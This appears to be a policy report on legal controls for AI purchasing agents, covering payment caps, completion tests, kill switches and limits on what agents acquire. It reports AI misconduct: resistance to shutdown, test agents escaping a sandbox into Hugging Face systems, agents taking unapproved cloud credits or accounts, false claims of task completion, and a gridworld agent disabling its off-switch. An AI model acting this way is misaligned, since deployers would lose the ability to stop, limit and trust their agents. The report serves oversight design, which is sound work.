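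PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that if a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and the agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, the purchase falls outside the approval. To block it, the card would need a list of permitted payees as well as a spending limit.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed sum, usually one dollar. Dakota's mandates can cap both the payments to each payee and the total across all payees, while AP2's standard constraints can't do both at once. But the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a US trade group for retail banks, warns that agents seeking lower fees may route payments outside the card networks, where customers might lose their rights to dispute a charge.

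### When the agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the purchasing agent orders $4,000 worth of boxes in the wrong size from an approved supplier. The payment is under every cap, and the supplier delivers what the agent ordered.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a consumer case in which an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company, and no rule settles which of them bears it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, requires the user to approve every purchase. This catches some of these mistakes, but Wagman expects the requirement to disappear.

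Payment law mostly turns on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is a different question from whether the purchase was any good.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers, typically to $50 if they report a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft. The protection doesn't cover transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop honouring that person's transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association concludes that consumers may therefore be liable for their agents' mistakes. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) sees a risk that banks will instead have to cover those mistakes. Part of the difficulty is that the exception refers to a "person", and software isn't one. A court could still leave the loss with the consumer, either by treating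 the transfer as the consumer's own act or by treating the company behind the agent as the person who received the login.

The Act covers only consumers' accounts, so it wouldn't help the manufacturer. For business transfers, US states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. It generally lets a bank treat a payment order as the customer's if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on, as well as any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders the bank accepts. A company that sends its bank a written cap is therefore in a better position than one that keeps the cap in an internal policy.

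In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires a provider to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer whose card was stolen may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 are similar, with a £35 limit. Under both regimes, businesses can contract out of several of these protections. Both also treat a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the agreed way, and a payment under a valid mandate probably meets that test, whatever the agent buys. The EU has been working on a replacement for the directive, so a drafter there should check which text is in force.

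### The banks' terms in November 2026

American banks have begun to address AI agents in their customer contracts. In October, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal agents in customers' accounts. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms, effective 24 November, that allow the bank to block third-party AI tools or treat their requests as if they came directly from the customer. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

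The banks have a point, because a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains. At the conference it covers, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

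Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance, for example to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. In the example of the wrong boxes, that is probably the manufacturer, which could have listed product codes in the mandate. In the holiday example, it is more likely the agent's provider, because a family can't be expected to write a specification for a holiday.

When the card industry introduced chip cards, it made whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bear certain counterfeit losses, which gave everyone a reason to upgrade. A law on agents could follow this precedent and put the loss on whoever skipped a check. A merchant that ignored the checkout mandate would refund the socks, and a provider that let a $7,000 payment through a $5,000 cap would cover the $2,000 excess if the company couldn't recover it from the supplier.

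### Caps for the purchasing agent

With the manufacturer's figures filled in, a spending clause might look like this:

> The deployer must pay for the agent's purchases only from one account set aside for the task. A payment provider independent of the deployer and the agent's provider must refuse any payment that would take total payments above $5,000 for one order, $10,000 to one supplier in any 30-day period, or $40,000 overall in any 30-day period. All mandates, cards and credentials for the task count towards the same totals, and replacing or amending one does not reset them. The payment provider must count each payment when it authorises it. Only a named officer may raise a cap, using a login the agent cannot reach.

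The new supplier cap limits the loss to at most $10,000 in 30 days, instead of $40,000, if a fraudster gets onto List B by posing as a cardboard company. The factory normally spends $15,000 a month, so it would need at least two suppliers. If moving $5,000 of orders to the second supplier forfeits a 5% discount, the cap costs the company $250 a month.

Spending $10,000 with each of six suppliers would total $60,000 and exceed the overall cap, so the provider has to enforce the supplier caps and the overall cap together. With AP2's standard constraints, the manufacturer could sign one mandate per supplier or one for all of them, but neither option enforces both kinds of cap. The protocol also lets people define new constraints, such as a custom supplier cap. A verifier must reject any constraint it doesn't recognise, which would prevent overspending but might also block legitimate purchases.

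A separate rule is needed against splitting a large purchase to stay under the order cap, since the payment provider may not be able to tell that two payments are for the same purchase.

### Spending the payment system never sees

| Spending | What the payment provider sees | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on credit | Nothing until the company pays the invoice | The gateway, if it counts orders as the agent places them |
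| Servers on a cloud account | One monthly charge from a familiar payee | A limit that shuts the servers down |
| Barter, such as old pallets for tape | Nothing | A ban in the task scope, and stock records |
| Boxes charged to another department | Nothing, because only the company's ledger changes | The same cap in the accounting software |

Buying on credit is the largest gap in a payment cap for a purchasing agent. Suppose suppliers give the manufacturer 60 days to pay, and the agent orders $40,000 of packaging in each of three 30-day periods. By day 90, the agent has committed $120,000, but the payment provider has processed only the $40,000 for the first period.

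Refusing the later payments wouldn't undo the orders either. The company would still owe the money, possibly with interest. A payment cap is a hard limit on spending only when payment comes before the commitment or at the same time, as with the shoes. For purchases on credit, it limits only how fast money leaves the account, so the order checks borrowed from trading have to limit how much the company commits to spend.

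Cloud accounts have a similar delay. Twenty servers at $2 an hour each cost $28,800 over 30 days, and the bill may not arrive until the month ends. An email alert at $5,000 helps if somebody reads it. The purchasing agent doesn't need a cloud account, so its deployer should not give it one, but a coding agent may be able to start servers as part of its normal work.

### Should the law oblige payment providers to enforce caps?

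EU and UK law already lets customers and providers agree on spending limits for a card or other payment instrument. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation (2024) goes further and requires banks that offer instant euro transfers to let customers set a maximum per day or per payment, and to refuse any transfer that would exceed it. Extending that duty to agents' payments would be a modest step, because the customer would still set the limit.

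The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new US legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It proposes private network rules for developers, merchants and banks, like those that already govern cards. These rules suit technical matters such as the format of a mandate. Wagman doubts that they will settle liability, because every company negotiating them would prefer someone else to bear the loss. Wells Fargo's terms are consistent with that preference.

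Privacy is a serious objection to requiring more of payment systems. AP2 shows the cart to the merchant and the payment details to the credential provider, and the agent reveals to each only the constraints it needs to check. If a law made banks judge whether the factory needed more boxes, they would have to see its stock records and production plans, which is a reason to leave stock limits to the gateway. Several banks enforcing one total would have to share a record of who paid whom. Keeping each task's spending in one account avoids this, because a single provider can then track the total.

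Requiring banks to enforce spending caps on agents could also give them a pretext to block competitors' agents. Banks already reserve the right to block outside tools, and some are building competing ones. The law should let a payment provider refuse a payment that exceeds a cap, but not refuse an agent because another company made it. The provider's own assistant should face the same caps. Smaller payment firms would need time to build systems that reliably track each agent's total spending.

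The instant-payments rule lets customers change their limit at any time before they place a payment order, and a law on agents shouldn't copy this. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes a consultant complaining that banks check identity only at login. An agent that has logged in as the customer could therefore raise the limit to $50,000 and pay a minute later. Raising a cap should require a separate check that the agent can't complete, and the increase should take effect the next day.

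## Writing completion criteria and stopping conditions

If the purchasing agent reaches its spending cap halfway through the month, it can't pay for more boxes, but it can still request quotes and write to suppliers. A rule that ends its work altogether needs both a completion criterion, which defines when the task is done, and stopping conditions.

### Four endings

An agent's work can end because the task is done, the budget or time has run out, something has gone wrong, or a person has withdrawn the agent's authority. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in simulated environments, scores three endings separately: the agent reports a result, runs out of steps, or makes too many invalid moves. A deployer must also be able to stop the agent, which the benchmark does not allow for.

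| Ending | Who or what detects it | Evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | The gateway | Warehouse records and supplier confirmations | The gateway refuses further orders |
| Budget or deadline reached | The software that tracks budgets | Usage log and clock | The agent's permission ends |
| Something wrong | The gateway, or any employee | Missing data, repeated rejections, a complaint | The agent stays blocked until someone clears the fault |
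| Authority withdrawn | The person who withdraws it | A dated instruction | The agent keeps working until another ending applies |

Withdrawing an agent's authority always depends on a person. If the head of purchasing is on holiday and nobody else may stop the agent, it keeps working. The other conditions that end its authority should therefore take effect automatically wherever software can detect them.

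A stopping condition such as "something has gone wrong" must be defined by signs that software can count. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tests controls including a pattern breaker, which interrupts an agent stuck in a loop. The manufacturer could block its agent after five rejected orders in a row, or after it sends a supplier the same quote request three times in an hour. Neither rule would catch a single dishonest email, so every buyer should also be able to stop the agent.

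### A completion test that someone else can run

The agent's original instruction, to keep packaging in stock at the lowest cost, has no endpoint. To show that the agent had finished, someone would have to prove that no supplier would charge less for the boxes, and a cheaper quote could still arrive later.

"30 days of stock at or below the listed price" does have an end. For each product *i* on List A, the test is:

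$$s_i + o_i \ge 30\,u_i \quad \text{and} \quad p_i \le L_i$$

Here *s* is the number in stock, *o* the number on order, *u* the expected daily use, *p* the price the agent paid and *L* the listed price. If the factory expects to use 40 medium boxes a day and has 700 in stock and 500 on order, it has exactly 30 days' supply. Anyone with the warehouse records and the price list can check this.

The 60 days in the task scope remain the ceiling, and the completion figure should be well below it. Suppose both were 60 days, or 2,400 medium boxes, and the supplier sold them in pallets of 500. An agent with 2,100 boxes would need more to finish, but the gateway would reject another pallet because it would exceed the ceiling.

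The agent also needs a way to report failure. If every supplier charges more than the listed price, the agent can't pass the test. Unless it can report that, it can only keep trying or falsely claim success.

An agent shouldn't decide for itself whether it has met its completion criteria. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) took 36 tasks and altered each in eight ways, such as omitting part of the answer or changing a figure, to produce 288 cases in which an agent should have continued. A self-check accepted 252 of them as complete. A second model that read the whole record accepted only 56, but it also rejected half of the 36 valid completions. A rule-based verifier outside the agent made no errors of either kind.

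Liu designed both the verifier and the faults, so the verifier's perfect score mostly shows that it catches the errors it was built to catch. Liu also tested old models. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, an independent verifier agreed with 88% to 98% of the agents' claims of success, depending on the set-up. That is much better, but at the low end about one in eight claims of success was still wrong.

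Independent checks can fail too. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) propose a design in which an agent's work counts as done only when it passes a check the agent can't edit. They found that 47 of their own published checks could pass because the item to be examined was missing. "No product on List A is below 30 days' supply" has this fault, because it is true when List A is empty.

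They also describe checks in which the agent supplies the answer. If the gateway used the agent's own forecast of daily use, the agent could finish early by forecasting 20 medium boxes a day, or postpone completion by forecasting 400, which would also raise the 60-day ceiling from 2,400 boxes to 24,000. The figure should come from the production schedule, which the agent can read but not change.

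After repairing their checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the checks caught them all. When they introduced new kinds of damage, the checks missed 23.3%. A regulator should therefore ask when a deployer last tested its completion check against errors the check's author hadn't seen.

A weak check is more likely to pass an unfinished job if the agent can submit it repeatedly. If a check wrongly passes 2% of unfinished jobs and its errors are independent, an agent that can submit the same unfinished job 30 times has a 45% chance of passing. With three attempts, the chance is about 6%.

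Once the gateway has recorded a job as complete, an auditor can apply the full-stockroom test to whatever the agent does next. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of agent failures, uses the term "termination miss" for cases where an agent keeps reasoning or using tools after producing its final answer. A purchasing agent that sent more quote requests at that point would be an example.

### Tasks with no natural end

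An agent that monitors suppliers' prices can finish today's check, but it must check again tomorrow whatever it finds. Restocking also recurs, because the factory uses boxes every day. A deployer can divide restocking into jobs that each have a completion test, and start a new job only when a product falls below, say, 20 days' supply. The series of jobs still needs an end, which only a date can provide.

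Legislatures do something similar with sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Many licences also expire unless the holder applies again and shows that it still qualifies.

A duty to review an AI system doesn't put an end date on the permission to run it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest AI models to re-evaluate their safeguards every year. A developer that skipped the review would have broken the law, but its permission to run the model wouldn't have expired.

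Renewal doesn't guarantee much scrutiny either. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, possibly for good reasons.

The licence is the better model for agents because whoever wants to keep an agent running has to argue for it. With a 90-day term, the head of purchasing would have to make that argument about four times a year. After the first year, someone outside the purchasing team should decide whether to renew, since the team that benefits from the agent has little reason to end it.

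Fixed terms can be dangerous when people depend on the agent. If a fraud-monitoring agent stops because a manager forgot to renew its term, nobody is monitoring for fraud. The rule should require a warning two weeks before the term ends, and a person or a simpler program that can take over.

### Why an instant stop can be unsafe

Machine builders have long had to decide how quickly to cut the power when stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column of the table applies them to the purchasing agent.

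| Category | Machine | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Every system refuses the agent's requests at once |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Open steps are finished or cancelled, then the agent loses its access |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | The agent pauses and keeps its access |

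The *Glossary* from robot-arm maker Universal Robots explains that a category 0 stop can take the arm off its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still.

Stopping an agent instantly can also cause problems if it is partway through a task. Suppose it has ordered $2,000 of boxes from one supplier, then placed a second order with another supplier that made a better offer, and is about to cancel the first. An instant stop would leave the company with both orders.

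But a controlled stop is a bad idea if the agent carries it out and its behaviour is the problem. An agent that has been lying to suppliers shouldn't get ten more minutes to write to them. Universal Robots uses category 0 for faults in the safety-related parts of the control system, presumably because a faulty controller can't be relied on to bring the arm to rest. After a suspected fault, the deployer should likewise cut off the agent at once and have an employee or conventional software deal with the open orders.

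Category 2 suits an agent that is waiting for approval. *Stop Category*, from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, warns that this category may not be used to shut down a machine when there is danger. A "paused" agent whose passwords still work is like a machine with the power still on. According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, the stops a machine must have depend on a risk assessment and the machine's functional requirements. A law on agents could require the deployer to choose a category for each of the four endings before the agent starts.

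### What "stopped" has to mean

Unlike SB 1047, which listed what should stop, the EU AI Act describes how a system should do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This allows a controlled stop, but the article doesn't define a safe state. A provider could argue that the purchasing agent is in a safe state as soon as its model stops producing text, even if a duplicate order is on its way.

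SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and all its derivatives, where the developer controls them. Derivatives included copies combined with other software, so an agent built on the model could count. The bill didn't mention a safe state, but it required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

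That definition is both too broad and too narrow for a deployer. Applying it would stop every customer's agents to deal with one manufacturer's purchasing agent. It wouldn't stop a copy that the manufacturer ran on its own servers, outside the developer's control, or affect the manufacturer's open orders.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require large AI companies to be able to suspend a single account or user as well as shut down a whole system. After an emergency order from the Secretary of Homeland Security, the company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had complied, which the government would verify. But the bill does not define "shut down", and it covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. It had not passed by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's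 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

California's governor also revived the idea of a kill switch in a September order, Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asks experts to consider a shutoff but doesn't yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

A definition for deployers should cover at least five things that can outlast the agent's last action:

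| What remains | How it causes trouble | When it counts as stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | A helper keeps requesting quotes | No helper can run |
| Scheduled jobs | A 6 a.m. task starts the agent again | The deployer has removed or disabled every job |
| Credentials | Another program uses the agent's login | Every system refuses the login |
| Open orders | Boxes and invoices keep arriving | A named employee has taken over each order |
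| Stored copies | Someone restarts the agent from its saved memory | Nobody can run a copy without new authorisation |

Deployers should not delete an agent when they stop it. Investigators may need its memory and logs, and a deployer that erased them could hide what went wrong.

### Keeping the stop outside the model

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports tests showing that models differ widely in whether they obey instructions to stop, and that the wording of the instruction matters. A deployer therefore needs a hard limit to satisfy a stopping rule, because telling the model to stop isn't enough.

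An external stop can also fail. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that in September 2026 an automatic stop at OpenAI didn't take effect, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Hemingway recommends controls that fail closed, meaning that a broken control blocks the agent. For example, the purchasing agent's permission could expire every 15 minutes unless a separate control system renewed it. If that system crashed, the agent would lose access within 15 minutes.

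### A stopping clause for the purchasing agent

> 1. A restocking job is complete when warehouse records and supplier confirmations show at least 30 days' supply of every product on List A, including goods on order, and the agent has paid no more than the listed prices. The gateway must run this test. If List A is empty or any record is missing, the job is not complete.
> 2. The agent must not be able to change anything the test relies on. It may submit a job for testing up to three times, and may report at any time that it cannot complete the job. After a third failure or such a report, the head of purchasing must decide what happens next.
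> 3. Once a job is complete, the gateway must refuse further orders until a product falls below 20 days' supply.
> 4. The agent must stop when its term or any budget runs out, when a fault on the deployer's written list occurs, or when any buyer orders it to stop. Only the head of purchasing may restart it.
> 5. When the agent stops, the gateway must block new orders and discard any unsent ones. A named employee must decide whether to keep or cancel each order already sent. If nobody has decided by one hour before a free cancellation period ends, the gateway must cancel the order. An order that the deployer cannot cancel free of charge stands unless the employee cancels it.
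> 6. The agent has stopped only when none of its processes, helpers, scheduled jobs or stored copies can run, every system rejects its credentials, and a named employee has taken over each open order. The deployer must preserve the agent's logs and memory.
> 7. The stop must work without relying on the model. The deployer must test it before deployment and at every renewal, including mid-order and with the automatic stop disabled.

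Suppose the agent's term ends at noon on day 90 with four pieces of work unfinished:

| Unfinished work | What happens |
|---|---|
| A $1,200 tape order that the gateway has not sent | The gateway discards it |
| A $450 box order, sent at 10 a.m. and cancellable for 24 hours | An employee decides, or the gateway cancels it at 9 a.m. the next day |
| A $2,400 order for printed boxes that the company can't cancel free of charge | The order stands unless an employee cancels it |
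| A quote request that a supplier has not answered | A buyer reads the reply |

Cancelling by default could leave the factory short of boxes if the employee forgets to confirm an order the factory needs. Keeping orders by default would be worse after a fault, because the company would have to accept whatever the agent had bought. The employee's deadline also has to fall within the supplier's cancellation period. If the clause gave the employee one working day, an order sent on a Friday could become final over the weekend.

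The agent can't write a handover note once the gateway has cut it off. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget for the note, and this works when the budget runs out. After a fault, the employee should rely on the gateway's own list of open orders, since the agent's account may be wrong. The invoice for the printed boxes may arrive weeks after the agent's payment mandate has expired, in which case a buyer will have to pay it with their own login.

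## Capping what an agent acquires and changes

After the purchasing agent stops on day 90, the company still has whatever the agent acquired, such as supplier accounts, long contracts or working logins. Budgets for money, time and computing limit what an agent uses, while the maximum stock level limits a result of the agent's work. A drafter can set similar limits on other things an agent acquires or changes.

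The main argument for capping what an agent acquires and changes is that the money and computation it uses predict these poorly. An exclusive contract may cost nothing to sign, and copying a password takes a second. A token budget also lets an agent do more as models improve, whereas a limit of five login credentials stays the same whichever model runs the agent. The drawback is that someone has to find and count what the agent has, which is harder than checking its spending on an invoice.

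### How $5,000 becomes $63,000

Suppose the manufacturer rewrites the task scope so that the agent may resell surplus boxes and reinvest the proceeds, and keeps renewing its term for a year. The agent starts with $5,000. Each week it spends its whole balance on boxes and sells them for 5% more. After *n* weeks it has:

$$W_n = 5{,}000 \times 1.05^{n}$$

After 52 weeks, that is about $63,000. No real box market would pay 5% a week for a year, but a lower return would also compound, more slowly. The table applies one limit at a time.

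| Limit | When it binds | Agent's balance after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Net outlay: what the company pays in, minus what it gets back | Never | $63,000 |
| Gross orders: $40,000 in any 30 days | Week 13 | About $28,000 |
| Holdings: $5,000 under the agent's control | Week 1 | $5,000, with $13,000 moved to the company |

The cap on net outlay never restricts the agent, because the company pays in $5,000 once and sales cover every later purchase. The cap on gross orders starts to restrict it after about three months. A 30-day period can contain five weekly orders, and the five ending in week 13 would total about $40,800, which exceeds the $40,000 cap. After that, the agent can still earn 5% on $40,000 of orders, or $2,000 every 30 days, so its balance keeps growing, but linearly.

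Neither spending cap covers the other things a trading agent would acquire, such as a seller's account on an online marketplace, a courier contract or a login for the customer database.

### What an inventory could count

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine later advised companies to inventory their agents' tools, credentials and network access, though a legal inventory could cover more.

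| What to count | How to measure it | Who can measure it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and assets | Cash, plus goods at the price paid | Bank and warehouse | Store credit with a supplier |
| Computing | Servers running and hours reserved | Cloud provider | Free trial accounts |
| Credentials | Working logins and keys, and what each one opens | The deployer's identity system | Accounts the agent opened on outside websites |
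| Copies and sub-agents | The number that can run, including stored copies | Agent platform | Copies on another platform |
| Contractual rights and duties | Total payable, longest term and any exclusivity | The gateway, if every contract passes through it | Terms in the small print |
| Influence over people or markets | The share of a supplier's sales that depends on the company | The supplier | Informal promises |

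An auditor can fill some of the gaps by comparing records. For example, the identity system won't show an account on an outside website, but the mail server may hold the account's confirmation email.

The inventory also has to be compared with what the task required. *SysAdmin* does this for agents that look after computers by defining the minimum resources and permissions each task needs, then checking for anything the agent acquires beyond them. If an agent has to set up secure remote login and also adds its own key to the administrator's account, the key is the excess. Deciding what a task needs still takes judgement. The AI judges in that study tended to flag too much, and the researchers had to revise the judges' instructions.

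*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) relied on system records instead. In one of its seven tasks, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget. It can either request an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, the agent can run a job under a higher-quota account that it wasn't assigned. Software then checks whether the credits moved or which account the job ran under.

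Across ten models, the researchers recorded such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). The rules allowed the shortcuts in some of those runs. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. An inspector should therefore check the inventory soon after an agent runs out of permitted ways to finish its task.

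The labels describe what an agent did without attributing a cause. This suits a regulator, who can prove that credits moved from one team to another without having to prove why.

### Relative reachability

An inventory covers only the things its author thought of. AI safety researchers have tried to avoid this limitation with impact measures, which are general formulas for how much an agent changes its surroundings. The agent loses points for the change, which encourages it to do its task less disruptively.

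Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the situations that an agent's actions put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Here *s*<sub>t</sub> is the current state of the world and *s*′<sub>t</sub> is a baseline to compare it with. *S* is the set of all possible states, and *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, on a scale of 0 (impossible) to 1. The designer chooses a number β, and at each step the agent receives its task reward minus β times this penalty.

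Suppose only four states matter, and in each one next month's boxes come from a different supplier. An ordinary order leaves all four possible, so it scores 0. An exclusive contract with one supplier rules out the other three and scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated boards where an agent moves from square to square.

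| Baseline | What it compares the present with | How an agent can go wrong | The purchasing agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | It takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt, so a hungry diner can't eat it | It stops the factory from using up boxes |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break | It restocks, gets the credit, then returns the boxes |
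| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | It causes damage that appears only later, unless the measure looks ahead | It signs a contract whose fees start next year |

In the vase test, the agent undoes the benefit of its task to get back to the baseline, a failure called offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset because it penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it. With that baseline and a way of looking ahead, an agent penalised using relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase tests and in a third test with a box. An older measure, based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline, failed the box test with every baseline because it gave the same penalty for pushing the box aside as for jamming it in a corner.

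Comparing an agent's actions with doing nothing isn't always sensible, though. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee inside would spill anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee as it drives. They acknowledge that the exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, because it compares every pair of states.

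### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability ignores gains. If the purchasing agent obtained a login for the payroll system, it would put nothing out of reach and would score 0. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count gains as well. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue. It then penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

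$$P(a) = \sum_i \big|u_i(a) - u_i(0)\big|$$

$$\text{adjusted reward} = r(a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{P(a)}{\sum_i u_i(0)}$$

Here *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is the best score the agent could expect on extra goal *i* after taking action *a*, and *u*<sub>i</sub>(0) is the best it could expect after doing nothing. *P* is the penalty, *r* is the task reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The sum in the denominator, called the scale, keeps the result from depending on the units used to score the goals.

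Suppose the purchasing agent has three extra goals and could score 10, 10 and 20 on them if it did nothing. With the payroll login, it could score 14, 12 and 24. The penalty is the total change, 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, divided by the do-nothing total of 40 and multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.67, the value used in most of the experiments, the agent loses about 0.17 points. If the login would improve its purchasing score by only 0.1, the agent scores higher by doing nothing.

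In Turner and colleagues' five gridworld tests, the full method passed all five, the original form of relative reachability passed three, and an ordinary learning agent passed two. As few as five random extra goals were enough, which suggests that a designer needn't know in advance which side effects matter. But they expected relative reachability to pass every test too if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the results support those design choices more than the method as a whole.

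One test shows why a measure should count gains as well as losses. The agent is shut down unless it disables an off-switch in its first two steps. Disabling the switch preserves the agent's options, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalise it. Even the full formula, which also counts gains, gives too small a penalty if it looks only one step ahead, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch on the next step. With the experiments' settings and an extra goal of staying switched on, looking one step ahead would give a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, while comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. The version that passed the test simulated several steps ahead.

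Too much caution stops the agent from doing its job. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because finishing would have ended the test and left it unable to pursue any of the extra goals.

### From gridworlds to language models

Much of the later research tests agents for particular harms instead of penalising change in general. *HarvestBench* (2026) traces this history through MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark that scores harmful choices in text adventure games. *HarvestBench* tests whether language-model agents will give up resources in a game to avoid killing animals.

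In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation for language-model agents. They note that the original method requires knowing the best achievable score on every extra goal, has no principled way to choose λ and doesn't guarantee any limit on how often the agent misbehaves. In their version, several weaker models score each proposed action, and the penalty is the difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default. The software raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one, aiming for a failure rate that the user chooses.

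They tested this on 300 programming problems, where the most thorough of three proposed solutions sometimes contained a deliberate flaw.

| Setting | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the cautious default | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The method met its target closely, but at that setting an agent using it solved only about half as many problems as an agent without oversight. The method also controls an average over many decisions, so Overman and Bayati don't consider it well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

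Another candidate is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced a way to estimate empowerment for agents that work in text, and found that it correlated strongly with task performance. A legal ceiling on empowerment might therefore mostly restrict competent agents.

### Could a court use any of these measures?

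Courts already ask what would have happened otherwise when they calculate damages, so they are familiar with baselines. But they do this after the event, with expert witnesses and plenty of time, whereas a gateway has to approve or reject each order immediately.

The formulas also leave the most contestable choices to their user. The manufacturer's expert could pick extra goals that the payroll login doesn't affect, which would make the penalty zero. The regulator's expert could pick goals that make it large. The formula allows both choices. A target failure rate is easier to understand than λ, but a statute that tolerated misconduct in 5% of orders would be hard to defend.

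A drafter can still learn from the failures. The inventory should count gains as well as losses, and it should apply throughout the deployment. An agent inspected only on the last day of the month could return the surplus the day before, much as the simulated agent put the vase back.

### Laws that already cap holdings

Financial and competition law set thresholds for what a company holds without measuring its ambition.

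| Rule | Threshold | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on commodity futures | A number of contracts | The trader may not hold or control more |
| Exchanges' accountability levels | A number of contracts | The trader may have to explain, stop adding or reduce |
| International standard for banks | 10% of core capital owed by one counterparty | The bank reports the exposure |
| The same standard | 25% of core capital | The bank must not exceed it |
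| US merger notification | $133.9 million in 2026 | The parties notify the government and wait |

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021) extended federal limits on how many a trader can hold from nine farm products to 25 commodities, to prevent speculators from causing unreasonable price swings. Businesses that use futures to hedge a genuine commercial risk can get an exemption, so the limit depends partly on need. A rule for agents could likewise exempt boxes that the production schedule requires.

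According to the text on FindLaw, no person may "hold or control" positions above the limit. The word "control" matters for agents because software can't own anything but can control a bank login or a rented server.

Some limits tighten over time. In CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 150*, the limit for one set of contracts falls from 600 to 300 and then to 200 as each contract nears its end. An agent's maximum stock could fall the same way as day 90 approaches, leaving less stock for someone else to deal with.

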